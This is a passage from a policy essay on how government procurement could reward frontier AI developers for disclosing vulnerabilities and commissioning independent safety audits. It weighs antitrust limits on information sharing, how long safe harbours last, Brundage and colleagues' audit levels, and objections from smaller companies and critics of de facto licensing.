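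| Resembles lawful cyber sharing | Closer to the legal limit |
|---|---|
| Model vulnerabilities and signs of misuse | Model capabilities |
| Incident reports | Release dates |
| Defensive techniques | Investment in training and the pace of development |

Developers disagree about whether they need more antitrust protection. In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for one, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. Much of the disagreement arises because Amodei also wanted to coordinate a slower pace of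 development, which is far riskier for competitors to discuss than a jailbreak.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The agencies are already rewriting their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)).

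In July 2026 the Justice Department also relaunched its business review letters, which tell a company in advance whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The letters offer only limited assurance because the department can withdraw them, as it did four weeks later with one issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz (2026), *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Agency guidance also doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and at least one lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow the technology down (Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026)). According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, existing statutory protection for joint research only partly covers pacing agreements.

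European competition authorities don't need to prove a formal agreement, since an exchange of information can be enough, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). In February 2026 Britain's competition authority began investigating hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a company that supplied them with data services. These cases concern prices, but they suggest that using a go-between doesn't by itself make an exchange lawful.

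Government purchasing can avoid much of the risk if rivals never exchange information directly. The developer would report a finding to the agency, which would pass it to CAISI. CAISI would then tell other developers how the attack works and how to block it, leaving out the company's name, capability scores and release plans. This resembles the tiered sharing that the workshop in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* supported, in which many recipients get broad lessons and trusted technical bodies get sensitive details.

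The agency would need the developer's consent to share information from its bid, because American law forbids officials from disclosing a company's bid before they award the contract and protects trade secrets afterwards. It can ask for consent in the bidding documents. It should not give points for joining an agreement on release dates, because that would give competitors a reason to coordinate.

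### Rules that last

A developer that reports a flaw today may face consequences for years, so it has to estimate how long the government's promise of a safe harbour will last. If there is a 20% chance each year that officials withdraw it, the chance that it lasts five years is about one in three.

American purchasing policy gives developers little assurance that protection for their reports would last. Trump revoked Biden's conditions on federal land after six months. GSA's clause is still only a class deviation (Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026)), so the agency can change it quickly. A statute would provide the most durable protection. Without one, an agency could write the protection into each contract and state that it continues to cover earlier reports after the contract ends. Later officials could stop buying from the developer, but they would find it harder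 to use its old reports against it.

### Requiring an outside audit

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments build frontier AI audits into procurement, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. In these audits, independent experts with secure access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The government would specify the risks to cover, the accreditation auditors need and the level of assurance.

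Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. They recommend the first for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

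An audit mainly raises *f*. In the $200 million example, an audit that increased the chance of discovery from 10% to 40% would make disqualification a sufficient penalty. A first-level audit is unlikely to do that, because a company that controls what the auditors see can leave out the flaw. The case for a second-level audit is therefore much stronger.

The buyer could admit only bidders with a first-level audit and give extra points for a second-level one. The White House Accord's signatories promised to hire external auditors, so the buyer could also ask bidders for the findings of audits that developers are already paying for. Developers might then narrow the auditor's task, so the buyer would have to set the scope itself.

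Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models internally. That makes sense for safety, since a model can cause harm without being sold, but it fits badly with European procurement law. A European buyer could probably require an audit of the model it is buying and the systems that protect it, but would have to leave the rest to regulators.

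Auditors also need legal protection, because a developer whose share price fell after a critical audit might sue, and an auditor has far less money to defend itself. Brundage and colleagues think a carefully limited safe harbour could help, as long as it doesn't free both the auditor and the developer from responsibility for the same harm. They also acknowledge that procurement isn't enough on its own, because some frontier developers sell nothing to governments.

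### Objections

Many officials will say that they need the best model, whatever its developer discloses. This objection is serious in cyber defence, where a weaker model may miss an attack, but less so for drafting letters or searching documents, which several models do well. For cyber defence, awarding points for disclosure is better than making it a strict entry condition, because a clearly superior model can still win. An agency could also allow exceptions if a senior official signs a published explanation. Too many exceptions would teach developers that they can ignore the rule. Exceptions also carry a security risk, because the best model is the one whose undisclosed flaws could do the most damage.

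Smaller companies fear that such rules will favour the largest. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that developers of open models worry about customers moving to "government-approved" closed ones, since the White House testing framework appears to leave open models out. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) argued that the Pentagon's broadly worded guidance on buying unbiased AI could also deter smaller contractors.

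An audit takes a larger share of the profit on a small contract. If an audit costs $2 million, which is a guess, and the profit margin is 30%, it takes about 3% of the profit on a $200 million contract but two-thirds of the profit on a $10 million one. Agencies can limit the audit requirement to the most capable models, let resellers rely on the original developer's audit, and accept one audit for many contracts. They could also pay for small suppliers' audits. These measures would remove most of small suppliers' cost disadvantage, though large companies would still have better contacts in Washington.

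The hardest objection to answer is that procurement can make a voluntary programme compulsory without a vote in Congress. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* argues that if federal contracts or funding come to depend on the testing framework, leading developers may have little commercial choice but to join. The framework would then work like regulation without the usual transparency and procedural protections. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has called it a "de facto licensing regime".

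Developers can still refuse to sell to the government, and those that earn little from government sales, such as Anthropic, lose little by refusing. But a reward large enough to change a developer's behaviour is also hard to turn down.

A better answer is to give purchasing conditions the protections that people expect of regulation. The agency would publish its criteria, take comments, explain its decisions and allow appeals. Campus Technology reported that in August 2026 five Democratic senators asked for much of this in the White House framework, including public rules, independent experts and a way for developers to appeal. Agencies can already do most of this for unclassified purchases. If the government wants the same information from developers that don't sell to it, it should ask Congress for a law.
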